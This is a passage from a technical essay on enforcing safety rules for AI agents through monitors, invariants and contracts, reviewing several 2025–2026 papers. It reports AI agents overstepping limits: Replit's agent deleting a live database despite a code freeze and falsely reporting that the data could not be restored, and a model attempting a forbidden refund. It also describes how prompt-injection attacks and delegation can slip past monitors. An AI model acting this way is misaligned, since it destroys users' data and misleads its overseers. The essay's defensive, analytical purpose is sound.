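Partway through the study, the operator reviewed the first 15 incidents. The audit in place before each incident could not have prevented any of them, though it could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The guards added afterwards would block at least part of the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases. Wu concludes that an audit is good at stopping old failures from recurring but cannot predict new ones.

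The conclusion may be right, but the count of zero is weak evidence for it. An incident entered the catalogue only if every automatic indicator had looked normal, so a failure that the audit caught in time could never be among the 15. We would need to know how many failures the audit stopped early, and the paper doesn't count them. The figure of 13 is also a judgment, made by the people who wrote the guards, about what those guards would do.

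The operator tested the defences by deliberately creating 16 failures, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected weak spots. The checks missed some at first and detected all 16 only after the operator added guards for those. In one job that summarises notes, new instructions to the model reduced the kinds of unsupported claim they targeted by 53–92%. So the defences work against failures that somebody has already described. The paper does not show that the invariants caught new kinds of failure in normal operation.

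People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the service's output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow. Much larger operators also depend on their users to notice failures. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, complaints about Claude's answers in August 2025 were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback. The company investigated only when the complaints persisted, and found three infrastructure bugs.

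### Contracts derived from manuals

Developers can also derive conditions before anything goes wrong. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) studies agents that run in containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. Platforms such as Docker and Kubernetes routinely stop and replace containers, on the assumption that nothing inside needs to be kept. But agents need to remember conversations and finish long tasks.

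The researchers looked for conflicts between the official documentation of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and that of Docker, Docker Compose and Kubernetes. For example, LangGraph's server may take up to 180 seconds to finish its work after a stop signal, but by default Docker kills the program after 10 seconds. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted 45 candidate conflicts with supporting quotations. Two of the researchers rejected 11 of them and merged the rest into 14 "operational contracts", each a guarantee that must hold when the platform takes a specific action.

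They rated severity by whether anybody can undo the effect. It is high if no retry, restart or manual repair can restore the intended outcome, medium if recovery is possible, and low if the effect is recoverable and confined to one request. Four contracts rate as high:

- Saved state survives a restart of the program.
- Saved state survives the replacement of the container.
- All copies of the service use the same saved state.
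- Repeating an interrupted step does no harm.

This scale ignores the size of the loss, so a forgotten chat and a second payment get the same rating.

Nine of the 14 contracts, including the first three above, can be checked before deployment from the source code and configuration files alone. If the code keeps conversations only in memory, for instance, a restart will erase them. The contract about repeated steps needs a test on the running system because, as with the wallet's payments, the outcome depends partly on what an outside service does with a second request.

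Mastouri and colleagues applied the contracts to 433 open-source agent systems. Of the 265 that need to keep state, 37.4% lose it when they restart and 41.5% lose it when the platform replaces the container. In all eight systems whose files showed how long Docker gives LangGraph's server to shut down, the limit was 10 seconds instead of 180.

### Causing failures on purpose

If a check never reports anything, the system may be healthy or the check may be broken. A tester can find out which by fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure from the catalogue and seeing whether the check fires. Wu requires this test for every new check. One check did not fire, which led to the discovery that 67 of the service's checks had been doing nothing. Their code was in a field that the checking program never read, so the checking program ran empty code each time and recorded a pass. Other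 checks searched the code for a certain phrase and found it in their own text.

Mastouri and colleagues used fault injection to test their predictions. They restarted, killed or replaced the containers of 12 systems while the agents were working or holding a conversation. Of 16 predicted violations, 14 caused the expected failure. The other two were false alarms in one system, which used a ready-made container with safeguards that its public files didn't show. All seven predictions of success that gave a clear result were correct, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 40%.

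A working check may stay silent after an injected fault because the fault did not take effect or because the system never reached the dangerous situation. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing method for robots that records these possibilities separately.

The researchers began with published reports of hazards and unsafe behaviour in robots and other AI systems that act physically. They grouped reports with similar mechanisms and affected components into classes of safety failure. A report counted as support for a class only if it described harm, or a safety condition that a program could check without knowing whether the robot had completed its task. Two experts reviewed the grouping. The researchers then linked every class to at least one of eight fault operators, small programs that each cause a particular fault in a simulator. One operator hides an object from the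 robot's cameras, two alter the instruction, two change an object's position or friction, and three interfere with the robot's commands or their timing.

After each run, the method first looks for evidence that the fault occurred. If there is none, the test is invalid and does not count as a pass. Next, it checks whether the robot reached the dangerous situation the test was meant to create. For example, a fault in handing over a block tests nothing if the robot has already dropped the block. If the run passes both checks, the method looks at every step for violations of the safety conditions, such as a minimum distance or a maximum force.

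The tests covered six tasks and two control models. One of the models takes no verbal instructions, so some faults did not apply to it, which left 74 combinations of task, model and fault. EAST generated tests for all 74 and obtained valid evidence for 63. Simpler ways of choosing tests exposed the robots to danger about as often, so EAST's benefit was wider and more systematic coverage. In 82 runs, the robot completed its task but violated a safety condition on the way, for example by letting go of a block before the other arm was ready. A test that recorded only the final result would have counted these runs as successes.

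### How far a record of incidents can be trusted

Unlike an item in a hazard analysis, an incident proves that a failure is possible. One incident can be enough to justify a condition, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in 2025. Incidents also reveal failures that few analysts would think of. For example, an analyst would find nothing in the LangGraph or Docker manuals to suggest that a model might turn an error message into news about a company.

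Wu's 22 incidents come from one computer and one operator over eight weeks, and Wu warns against applying the paper's percentages elsewhere. The record also overrepresents failures that show up in messages, because most of the incidents were found by reading messages, so a job that damages files nobody opens may still be running unnoticed.

The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations whose kind has appeared only once. Only one of the 22 incidents is alone in its class, so the chance that the next incident will need a new class is about 5%. But Wu also counts at least 28 separate silent failures within those incidents and says that no two took the same form, which puts the chance that the next failure will take a new form at 100%. That is somewhat too high, since the missing import did recur, but together the estimates suggest that the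 next failure will fit one of the five classes and still get past the existing checks. The classes are complete only because they are broad, and a program cannot check for something as general as "a wrong assumption".

Mastouri and colleagues' work allows a comparison between conditions from manuals and conditions from incidents. They searched public code repositories and found 122 fixes for failures that followed a restart or a similar event. The contracts cover 111 of these. The other 11 concern problems common to all software in containers, such as a dead connection after a database restarts. This result probably overstates the contracts' coverage, because the search terms came partly from the contracts' subject matter.

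Two of the contracts require that the server restart after a crash and that an update leave it running. Neither matched any of the repairs, so a catalogue built only from those repairs would have omitted both. Yet when the researchers crashed or updated the server in systems they expected to violate these contracts, the failure occurred every time.

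## Tool-using agents: rules enforced before each action

Most of the checks on Wu's assistant run once a day, which is too late to stop a command that deletes a database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had declared a "code and action freeze". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the instructions allowed "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies.

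In Tianzhou's reconstruction (*How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, 2026), some queries returned no results, and the agent then ran `npm run db:push`, a command that can delete and recreate a database's tables. The agent also reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it (Fortune, 2025). An article from The Register, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), adds that the agent soon broke another freeze. Lemkin concluded that users of such tools cannot enforce one.

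The freeze existed only as text in the model's instructions, which the model could fail to follow. A monitor between the agent and the database could have enforced the freeze.

### Blocking the command

Suppose the monitor keeps a record of whether the freeze is on and which commands the user has approved. The rule for the database is then

□((freeze ∧ changes(next)) → next ∈ approved).

Here *next* is the command about to reach the live database, *changes* is true if that command would alter the data or the tables, and *approved* is the set of commands the user has approved but the agent has not yet run. Because *approved* records the relevant part of the past, the rule is an ordinary invariant. Lemkin's freeze also covered the app's code, so stating all of it would need a second condition.

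The monitor would have worked as follows:

1. The agent sends a query. A query changes nothing, so the monitor lets it through, and the result is empty.
2. The agent runs `npm run db:push`. The monitor holds back the database statements that this command produces. One of them is DROP TABLE, which deletes a table, so *changes* is true.
3. The freeze is on and *approved* is empty. Releasing the statement would violate the rule, so the monitor refuses and tells the agent why.
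4. The agent asks Lemkin. If Lemkin approves the exact statement, the monitor adds it to *approved*, lets it through on the next attempt, and then removes it from the set.

The second step depends on where the monitor sits. Nothing in the command's name suggests deletion, and Tianzhou points out that a sandbox would detect only a network connection to the database, so the monitor has to read the database statements. Tianzhou's company, Bytebase, sells software that does this. In the fourth step, the approval has to come directly from the user, not through the agent. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) notes that a model's statement that somebody approved an action is not evidence of approval.

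Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a different remedy, in which every new Replit app has one database for development and another for live data, and the developer moves changes between them by hand. If the agent has no access to the live database, nobody has to work out which of its commands are dangerous. This solution is better where it is available, but an agent that issues refunds or sends email has to act on live systems.

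### The argument for a runtime contract

Ng and colleagues want the word "safe" to describe runs rather than models, and they use the Replit incident as one of their examples. They argue that the software around a model should enforce a contract with two parts. The preventive part blocks dangerous actions, as in the steps above. The evidential part accepts a task as finished only when there is proof that does not rely on the model's own claims, such as the output of a test or a successful search for each cited court case. Under this contract, the Replit agent's claim that nobody could restore the data would not have been accepted without the log of an attempted restore.

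Ng and colleagues collected 52 incidents involving AI agents and language models from 2016 to January 2026. They judged that outside controls could have prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's Diplomacy-playing system CICERO, mainly to the model's goals.

These judgments benefit from hindsight, because it is easy to think of a control once we know what went wrong. In Wu's review, too, the guards that would have helped most came only after the incidents. So the survey supports the claim that outside controls can stop most known kinds of failure, but not the claim that developers would have had the right ones in place.

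The researchers also examined 12 agent systems. Eleven record the output of tools and nine record changes to files, but only two, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the OSWorld benchmark, require evidence before the agent can submit its work. Most products therefore already collect the material for an evidence check but leave the user to review it.

Ng and colleagues acknowledge that rules can be gamed, but argue that gaming a rule leads to visible violations that developers can fix within hours, while a flaw learned in training may stay hidden. This is too optimistic, because an agent that satisfies the letter of a rule, like the robot arm that avoided tilting a box by dropping it, triggers no alarm from that rule.

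### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor which can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from the finite run so far, and it is too strict if it halts a run that could still have turned out acceptable. So it must halt only when no continuation is acceptable. Every unacceptable run must therefore reach such a point, which is Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property.

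A monitor can enforce a safety property in practice only if it can compute the condition and control the event that would violate it. For example, it can refuse a database command, but it cannot stop a deadline from passing.

A rule that the agent must eventually close every database transaction it opens is a liveness property, and halting the agent halfway would only leave the transaction open. Later work, including that of Ligatti, Bauer and Walker on "edit automata", allows monitors to insert and suppress actions. Such a monitor could close the transaction itself when the agent stops, or hold back the deletion of a table until a backup has finished. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose a similar power for agents, in which a mediator may allow, block or rewrite an action, but they report no experiments.

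These powers are less useful for agents than for many other programs, because an agent usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. A monitor therefore cannot hold back an action for long without stopping the agent's work.

### When the answer is "not yet known"

For some rules, a monitor cannot determine during a run whether the agent is complying. One example is the liveness property □(request → ◇reply), which means that every refund request eventually gets a reply. Just after a request, a verdict of "violated" would stop the agent before it could reply, and a verdict of "satisfied" would be wrong if the agent never replied.

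*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore uses four verdicts. A run can satisfy or violate a rule, either permanently or only for now. After the request, the reply rule is violated for now. Lemkin's freeze, if it has no end date, is satisfied for now until an unapproved change takes place, and is permanently violated from then on.

Their monitor blocks an action only if the action would make a violation permanent. When the session ends, the provisional verdicts become final, and a missing reply counts as a failure. By then the monitor can report the failure but not prevent it. This problem doesn't arise for safety properties. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for these properties, checking during the run finds the same violations as checking the complete log, provided the environment behaves as assumed.

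Even for a safety property, blocking works only under certain conditions. Ferrando lists four:

- Every effect has to pass through the monitor. If the Replit agent could write a script that opened its own connection to the database, the monitor would never see the command.
- The system has to check and carry out actions one at a time. Two payments checked simultaneously can each fit within a spending limit and together exceed it.
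- The monitor has to reject every action that would break the rule.
- If a check fails or takes too long, the system must block the action instead of letting it through.

Ferrando also distinguishes an attempt from an effect. If the rule were "the agent never *asks* to make an unapproved change", one such request would violate it permanently, even if refused. A monitor that blocks everything while a rule is violated would then refuse even the command Lemkin approved in step 4. So *next* refers to a command about to reach the database, not one the agent has merely proposed.

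### One rule in four systems

**AgentSpec**, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, has the simplest form of rule, with a trigger, a condition and a response. In words, the freeze would be:

- Trigger: the agent calls the database tool.
- Condition: the freeze is on, the statement changes live data, and there is no approval for it.
- Response: refuse the call and ask the user.

The condition applies to the situation at the moment of the call, so something else has to track earlier events such as approvals.

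**Agent-C**, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced, puts the order of events into the rule itself. Its language has words such as *Before* and *After*, and the freeze would look roughly like this:

`Before(run_sql(text = s), state(frozen()) == true && state(changes(s)) == true, approve(text = a), a == s)`

Agent-C translates this into logic. For every time t at which the agent runs a statement that changes data during a freeze, there must be an earlier time t′ at which the user approved the same text:

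∀t (run(t) ∧ frozen(t) ∧ changes(t) → ∃t′ < t (approve(t′) ∧ text(t′) = text(t))).

When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If the solver finds none, Agent-C blocks the call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C does this during text generation, checking the type of each argument as the model writes it and applying the rules once the call is complete. If the call fails this check, Agent-C returns to the start of the call and has the model generate a different one. Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal the probabilities needed for this, so with those models Agent-C discards the call and prompts the model again.

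The *Before* rule is weaker than the invariant above because it accepts an approval of any age, any number of times. A developer could fix this with another state function that reports whether the approval is still unused.

**ContrAgent**, the system from Xiao and colleagues, divides a rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent:

- Assumption: □(approval → signed by the user)
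- Guarantee: □((freeze ∧ changes) → approved)

If another program submits an unsigned approval, the monitor blocks the action but attributes the fault to the environment rather than the agent. ContrAgent turns each contract into a small state machine, so checking an action requires neither a solver nor a language model.

ContrAgent can also check contracts before any agent runs. A contract is *consistent* if some agent could fulfil it, and *compatible* if some environment could meet its assumption. ContrAgent also checks the whole set for conflicts. For example, "Change nothing during a freeze" and "Install security updates within 24 hours" are each reasonable, but an agent cannot obey both if an update arrives at the start of a two-day freeze.

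**ProbGuard** estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule later. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe each moment of a run by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the freeze is on and whether the last query came back empty. From records of past runs, ProbGuard counts how often one combination of answers follows another, which gives a model called a Markov chain. The freeze becomes a condition on a probability:

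P(□¬unapproved change) ≥ 0.9.

Suppose the agent got an empty result during a freeze 50 times in past runs, then immediately made an unapproved change 6 times and finished safely 44 times. ProbGuard adds one to each count so that possible events absent from past runs do not get a probability of zero. The estimated chance of staying safe is (44 + 1)/(50 + 2), or about 87%. This is below 90%, so ProbGuard intervenes before the agent has proposed anything forbidden.

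### Test results

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The table gives the percentages for the 115 shop tasks. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether the agent's actions comply with a written policy.

| Agent | Followed the rules | Followed the rules and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7 | 25.5 |
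| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 |

On the 50 airline tasks, Agent-C raised Claude's rate of following the rules from 70% to 100%, but its completion rate only from 42.0% to 43.5%. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%). Agent-C also increased Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

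The researchers wrote another 17 shop tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Claude carried out the harmful request in 29% of them on its own and in none with Agent-C. In one task from the original benchmark, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the purchase. Claude tried to make the refund, although its instructions forbade it. As in the Replit incident, a written instruction did not reliably prevent the action. Both closed models are more than a year old, so today's models may break fewer rules without Agent-C.

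ProbGuard's results show a trade-off between safety and task completion. In tests with a simulated household robot, its milder setting, which adds a warning to the agent's prompt, reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with the warning. The warning has the same weakness as Lemkin's freeze, since the model can ignore it.

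Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on seven driving scenarios, where it warned of every violation in advance. At the loosest setting there were no false alarms, but the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds, depending on the scenario. An earlier system, REDriver, gave at most 4.1 seconds of warning at its loosest setting and none in three scenarios. Wang and Wei learned each driving model from only 30 runs, which they acknowledge is far too few for the formal accuracy guarantee their method can provide.

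On four benchmarks, ContrAgent performed about as well as AI judges, trained classifiers and other guardrails. It checked each call orders of magnitude faster, and it always gives the same verdict on the same log.

### What 100% conformance leaves out

Agent-C's perfect score largely follows from its design, which allows a call only if it complies with the rules. The score measures compliance with those same rules, so it shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules are complete or strict enough.

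The score also depends on the facts that the rules refer to. Some of the shop's rules require the customer's explicit confirmation, which Agent-C cannot detect from an ordinary tool call. The researchers therefore gave the agent a tool called *action_confirmed*, which only records that the customer agreed. If the model calls it when the customer has not agreed, the run still counts as conforming. With a rule like this, protecting the database from the Replit agent would have depended on the agent not falsely claiming permission to change it.

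Third, the rules don't cover what the agent says. None of them would have caught the false claim that nobody could restore Lemkin's data, because the agent didn't need a tool to make that claim.

A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so an agent without a guardrail gets no credit for solving the customer's problem if it breaks a rule. The rise in completed tasks from 25.5% to 53.3% for Qwen3-32B means that many more customers got what they wanted within the policy. The rules may still have stopped the agent from finishing some tasks, but we can't tell because we don't know how many it finished by breaking rules when it had no guardrail. Measuring this would take a separate count, as with the permissiveness requirement for the airfield robot.

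### Attacks that take many forms

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, argues that a fixed set of rules cannot cover prompt injection attacks that vary enough. Zhang assumes that each rule catches one pattern, which consists of some triggering tool calls followed by a harmful one. If p₁ is the share of attacks that follow the most common pattern, p₂ the share for the next, and so on, then n rules can catch at most

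p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

How many attacks a set of rules can catch depends on how common the patterns they cover are, so one rule can catch 96% of attacks if a single pattern accounts for that many, while eight rules can catch only 8% if attacks are spread evenly across 100 patterns.

To test this, Zhang derived eight rules from 847 attack runs against GPT-4o mini and used them to monitor eight models. The rules caught 75% of attacks on a DeepSeek model, 69% on GPT-4o mini and 50% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tended to catch a smaller share when the attacks on a model followed more varied patterns. Zhang measured this variety as entropy, which is zero if every attack follows the same pattern, and found a correlation of −0.87 between entropy and the share of attacks caught. The models' general ability did not predict the share caught. Zhang suggests measuring entropy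 on about 50 attacks before deployment, and using a different kind of monitor if it is above 2 bits.

The drop from 75% to 6% is a reason not to test a monitor on one model and deploy it on another. The explanation for the drop is less secure. Zhang calculated each pattern's share using only the attacks the monitor missed, but the bound applies to all attacks. The stated bound for Gemini is 27%, yet the seven largest groups of missed attacks alone make up 40%. New rules that Zhang derived from attacks on Gemini itself caught no more than the old ones, and a ceiling of 27% cannot explain why the result stayed at 6%.

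Entropy can also be misleading. If one pattern made up 90% of attacks and a million others split the rest evenly, the entropy would be about 2.5 bits. Zhang's test would reject a rule-based monitor, even though a single rule could catch 90% of the attacks.

The best reply to the argument is that its assumption that each rule catches one pattern holds for rules that describe how an attack proceeds, but not for rules that describe the effect to be prevented. "No unapproved change to the live database" stops an attack whether the agent first read a malicious email, looked up a password or did something nobody has thought of, because every route ends in the same kind of database statement. This is another reason to derive conditions from hazards before looking at how those hazards could arise. A list of permitted actions works similarly because it blocks everything else. Zhang says the bound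 also covers such lists, but the proof does not apply to them.

Rules about effects do not help if the harmful effect looks like a legitimate one. One group of attacks in Zhang's data checks an account balance and makes a transfer some steps later, as an honest user might also request. A rule that blocked every transfer would make a banking agent useless. Information-flow labels can sometimes distinguish the two cases by tracking whether the recipient's details came from the user or from an untrusted document.

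Zhang recommends learned monitors such as ProbGuard where attacks vary, or rules that developers update regularly from recent attacks. A learned monitor can detect a risky situation that no single rule describes. But someone still has to specify which states are unsafe and which yes-or-no questions ProbGuard should evaluate at each moment, so it also misses harms that nobody listed.

### Translating policies automatically

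Writing rules like these takes skill, and most organisations have their policies only in ordinary language. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate the shop's policy into Agent-C's language, then ran the smallest model they tested, Qwen3-8B, under the translated rules. The agent followed the rules in 100% of tasks and completed 42.1% of them, the same as with the rules the researchers had written by hand. The generated rules contained some redundant checks.

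This is encouraging but limited evidence. The equal completion rate suggests that the checks did not stop the agent from finishing tasks. We learn little from the 100%, because Agent-C reaches 100% on whatever rules it enforces. The test covered one policy, which is short and already refers to things a program can look up, such as orders and payment methods. "NO MORE CHANGES" is harder to translate, because somebody has to decide whether a temporary table or a corrected typo counts as a change.

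Other systems add a proof. According to Xiao and colleagues, VeriGuard has a language model write the code that enforces a policy and then formally verifies that code. The proof can show that the code matches a formal specification, but not that the specification matches what the policy's writers meant.

People also make mistakes when translating policies into rules. The shop's policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The researchers' rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so it doesn't check that the card belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, an agent could send the money to a stranger's gift card without breaking the rule. Testing the rule on a refund like this one, which it should reject, would reveal the mistake.

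## Several agents sharing one state: invariants taken from policies and protocols

Two AI agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each sees only its own spending. If both spend at the same moment, each stays within its own limit, but together they spend $105,000, an error database engineers call write skew. Monitors like those in the previous section would miss this error if each agent had its own. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) uses this example to argue that some conditions need a checker that sees the whole system.

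Tighter limits for each agent could prevent the overspending, but they would also block purchases the budget allows. The budget lets either A or B spend, but not both. Separate rules can't capture this, because if A's rule permits $45,000 and B's rule permits $60,000, both agents can spend and still follow their own rules. Capping B at $55,000 would keep the total within the budget, but B could then never make its $60,000 purchase, even if A spent nothing. Showing both agents the total would not reliably prevent overspending, since each could read "$0 spent" at the same moment and then pay.

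Some conditions on a group of agents don't have this problem. If the rule were that no single purchase may exceed $60,000, each agent could check it alone.

### One component that decides

Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, borrows from Redux, a tool that keeps the parts of a web application consistent by sending every change through one place. Each agent sees only the part of the shared state that it needs for its work, and it can't change even that part. It can only propose a change. A component called the meta-agent sees the whole state and handles proposals one at a time:

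1. It works out the state that the change would produce.
2. It tests that state against each invariant in turn and stops at the first failure.
3. If every invariant holds, the new state replaces the old one.
4. If an invariant fails, the state stays as it was. Depending on the invariant, the meta-agent either rejects the proposal or refers it to a person.

Each decision adds one entry to a permanent log, and a refusal includes the name of the invariant that failed. The meta-agent only runs through a checklist, so it does not need a language model, despite its name.

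In the budget example, suppose A's proposal arrives first. It would bring the total to $45,000, so the meta-agent accepts it. B's proposal would then bring the total to $105,000, so the meta-agent rejects it and logs the budget rule as the reason. According to Sterling, every multi-agent app in one popular GitHub collection either avoids such problems by keeping coordination trivial or uses a weaker check, such as asking a language model whether a change is acceptable.

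### The preservation theorem

Sterling proves that if the initial state satisfies all the invariants, so does every state the system can reach, whatever the agents propose and in whatever order. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Each step preserves the invariants because it either leaves the shared state unchanged or replaces it with one that has just passed the meta-agent's test.

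The theorem covers agents that hallucinate or follow an attacker's instructions, because it assumes nothing about the proposals. It even covers bugs in the code that works out the new state, since the meta-agent tests what that code produces. But it does rest on other assumptions:

- Only the meta-agent can change the shared state, and its own code works as designed.
- Each invariant depends only on the state and expresses what the policy's writers meant.
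- The shared state matches the world. If A can also pay from an account outside the system, the recorded total may stay at $45,000 while the real one rises.

This proof can use the budget condition without strengthening it, whereas the robot near the wall needed a stronger, inductive invariant. The meta-agent can always refuse a proposal, which leaves the budget unchanged, but a robot keeps rolling if its controller refuses to act. The design therefore suits records that change only when someone changes them, but not deadlines, which can pass while there is no proposal to check.

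A person who receives a referred proposal may commit a state that violates the invariants, so the theorem holds only if every human decision preserves them. All other work stops while the person decides, so that the decision is about the current state. The log records any invariants the decision violates.

An override can also block later work. Suppose a manager approves B's purchase and the total reaches $105,000. The meta-agent tests every later proposal against all the invariants, so it can't approve even one that costs nothing until somebody reduces the total or raises the budget.

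### From billing rules to conditions

Sterling created the design to apply the billing rules of AHCCCS, Arizona's public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One set of rules covers urine drug tests. A presumptive test gives a general result such as "opioids detected", and only a more expensive definitive test can confirm it. The number of definitive tests the programme pays for depends on how long ago the patient last tested positive. It pays for one every 7 days in the first 30 days after a positive test, and three in 90 days once at least 90 days have passed.

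In Sterling's example, a patient, David, is in the 90-day group and has a negative definitive test on 23 March. On 26 March a presumptive test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a definitive test that day to confirm it. A billing agent that still has David in the 90-day group counts this as the second of three tests and expects the programme to pay. But the positive result has moved David to the 0–30-day group, and this is his second definitive test in a week, so the programme will not pay. Separate agents for lab orders, billing and clinical records each hold part of the information, as the two spenders did.

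The condition that prevents this mistake doesn't come from a list of failures. An expert first writes an ontology, which is a structured description of the things, processes and rules in a field. A language model then extracts invariants from two kinds of entry:

- **Policy rules.** Each rule gives at least one invariant, such as the limit on definitive tests.
- **Preconditions of processes.** Each statement that a process cannot happen until something else is true gives an invariant. Sterling's other main example is the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, where the precondition for publishing a flaw is normally that a fix is available.

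The model also lists the parts of the state that each invariant refers to. If only one agent's work involves those parts, that agent can check the invariant; otherwise, the meta-agent must check it. To test the full set of invariants, an expert follows a patient through the process and looks at each step for a change that should be impossible but that no invariant blocks.

Turning a policy rule into a condition on the state takes care. An obvious version of the limit for David's new group is

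□(group = 0–30 days → definitive tests in the past 7 days ≤ 1).

This blocks the claim of 26 March. But suppose David had already had two definitive tests that week while in the 90-day group, which the rules allow. Recording the relapse would then put him in the 0–30-day group with two tests in a week, so the meta-agent would refuse to record it. An invariant should restrict the system's decisions without preventing it from recording facts. One solution is to store the patient's group on the day of each test, and to require only that each claim was within the limit for that group.

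Policy rules can also contradict one another. In Sterling's list for vulnerability disclosure, one invariant forbids publication until a fix has been released and an agreed period of secrecy has ended. Another permits publication without a fix once that period has ended. If the software's maintainer never releases a fix, the second rule allows publication but the first forbids it for as long as the flaw stays secret. The meta-agent enforces both, so the stricter one prevails and users may never hear of the flaw. An expert following a vulnerability through the process would not find this problem, because the expert is looking for forbidden steps that the invariants allow. The permissiveness check for the airfield robot was designed to find permitted steps that the invariants block, such as this one.

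### Thirty properties for agents that delegate

Communication protocols are another source of conditions. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) starts from MCP, which connects agents to tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a Google protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another. In its example, a user asks a financial planner to "create a budget and invest $1,000". A host agent divides the request into subtasks for a data agent, a planning agent that calculates the risk, and a transaction agent that makes the investment. The host arranges the subtasks in a graph of their dependencies. Each subtask then moves through states such as "ready", "in progress", "failed" and "completed".

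From the protocols' specifications and reference software, the researchers derived a model of such systems and wrote 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for a subtask. They use temporal logic, including CTL, the notation from the airfield robot's requirements, so AG means "always" and AF means "eventually", on every future. One safety property is that no subtask *t* starts before the subtasks it depends on have finished:

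AG(start(t) → every subtask that t depends on is completed).

In the example, the transaction agent cannot invest before the planning agent has calculated the risk. One liveness property is that every subtask eventually ends in some way:

AG(created(t) → AF(completed(t) ∨ error(t) ∨ cancelled(t))).

One of the two failures that Allegrini and colleagues say these systems are prone to is circular delegation, in which agent A passes a task to agent B, which passes it back, and so on without end. This violates the liveness property, so a monitor could never report it. If the state includes the chain of agents that have handled the task, a developer can add a safety property that a monitor can enforce, such as that no agent appears twice in a chain.

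The other failure is privilege escalation. An agent without access to a sensitive tool gives an innocent-sounding task to an agent that has access, and in this way gets the tool used on its behalf. The researchers' main defence is a safety property that the host agent may call only agents and tools that have passed validation:

AG(call(e) → validated(e)).

This keeps out unvetted agents, but it doesn't prevent the failure if both agents have passed validation. A condition on the whole chain would prevent it, for example that a tool runs only if every agent in the chain has permission to use it. But that would also forbid much useful delegation, since an agent often delegates a task because another agent has access that it lacks.

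Allegrini and colleagues specified these 30 properties but did not report checking any of them with a model checker. In their case study, they argue informally that certain properties would protect specific parts of the system, and they assume that the validation process works correctly. They leave it to future work to derive models from real code and search those models for violations.

A search would be useful even before there is any code, because some properties that are reasonable when nothing goes wrong conflict after a failure. Suppose the data agent fails permanently. The planning subtask depends on its data, so the safety property above prevents planning from ever starting. Another of the 30 properties requires every subtask in the plan to start eventually, so no system can satisfy both. Two more properties require the host agent to answer every request, but only after every subtask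 has started. Unless the host agent makes a new plan, it cannot tell the user that the investment failed without violating one of these properties.

### What policies and incidents each miss

Policies quickly provide conditions that people have already agreed on, including some that nobody has broken yet. The limit on David's tests is in the programme's rules, but a catalogue of incidents would include it only after the programme had refused a claim. An FMEA might miss it, because David's case can arise when the billing agent works correctly from outdated information. Protocols similarly provide conditions on the order of events across several components. An auditor can also check coverage by going through a written policy and asking which invariant enforces each rule, which is impossible with a list of failures that have not happened yet.

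However, policies and protocols contain little about how software goes wrong. Developers learned from incidents about the wallet's confirmation bug and the model that turned error messages into industry news, and an analyst would not have found either by reading a billing manual.

Policies also reflect their authors' concerns. The limit on drug tests controls what the programme pays for. If the meta-agent refuses the claim for David's second definitive test, every billing invariant holds, but a patient who has just relapsed may go without the test or have to pay for it. A hazard analysis that started from harm to the patient would probably list both outcomes. In Sterling's design, a person decides the clinical response to a relapse, as the programme's rules require.

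A developer can use both sources for the same condition. The policy supplies the limit of $100,000, and a catalogue of failures supplies ways the system might exceed it, such as retrying a payment that only seemed to fail.

### From the design to the running code

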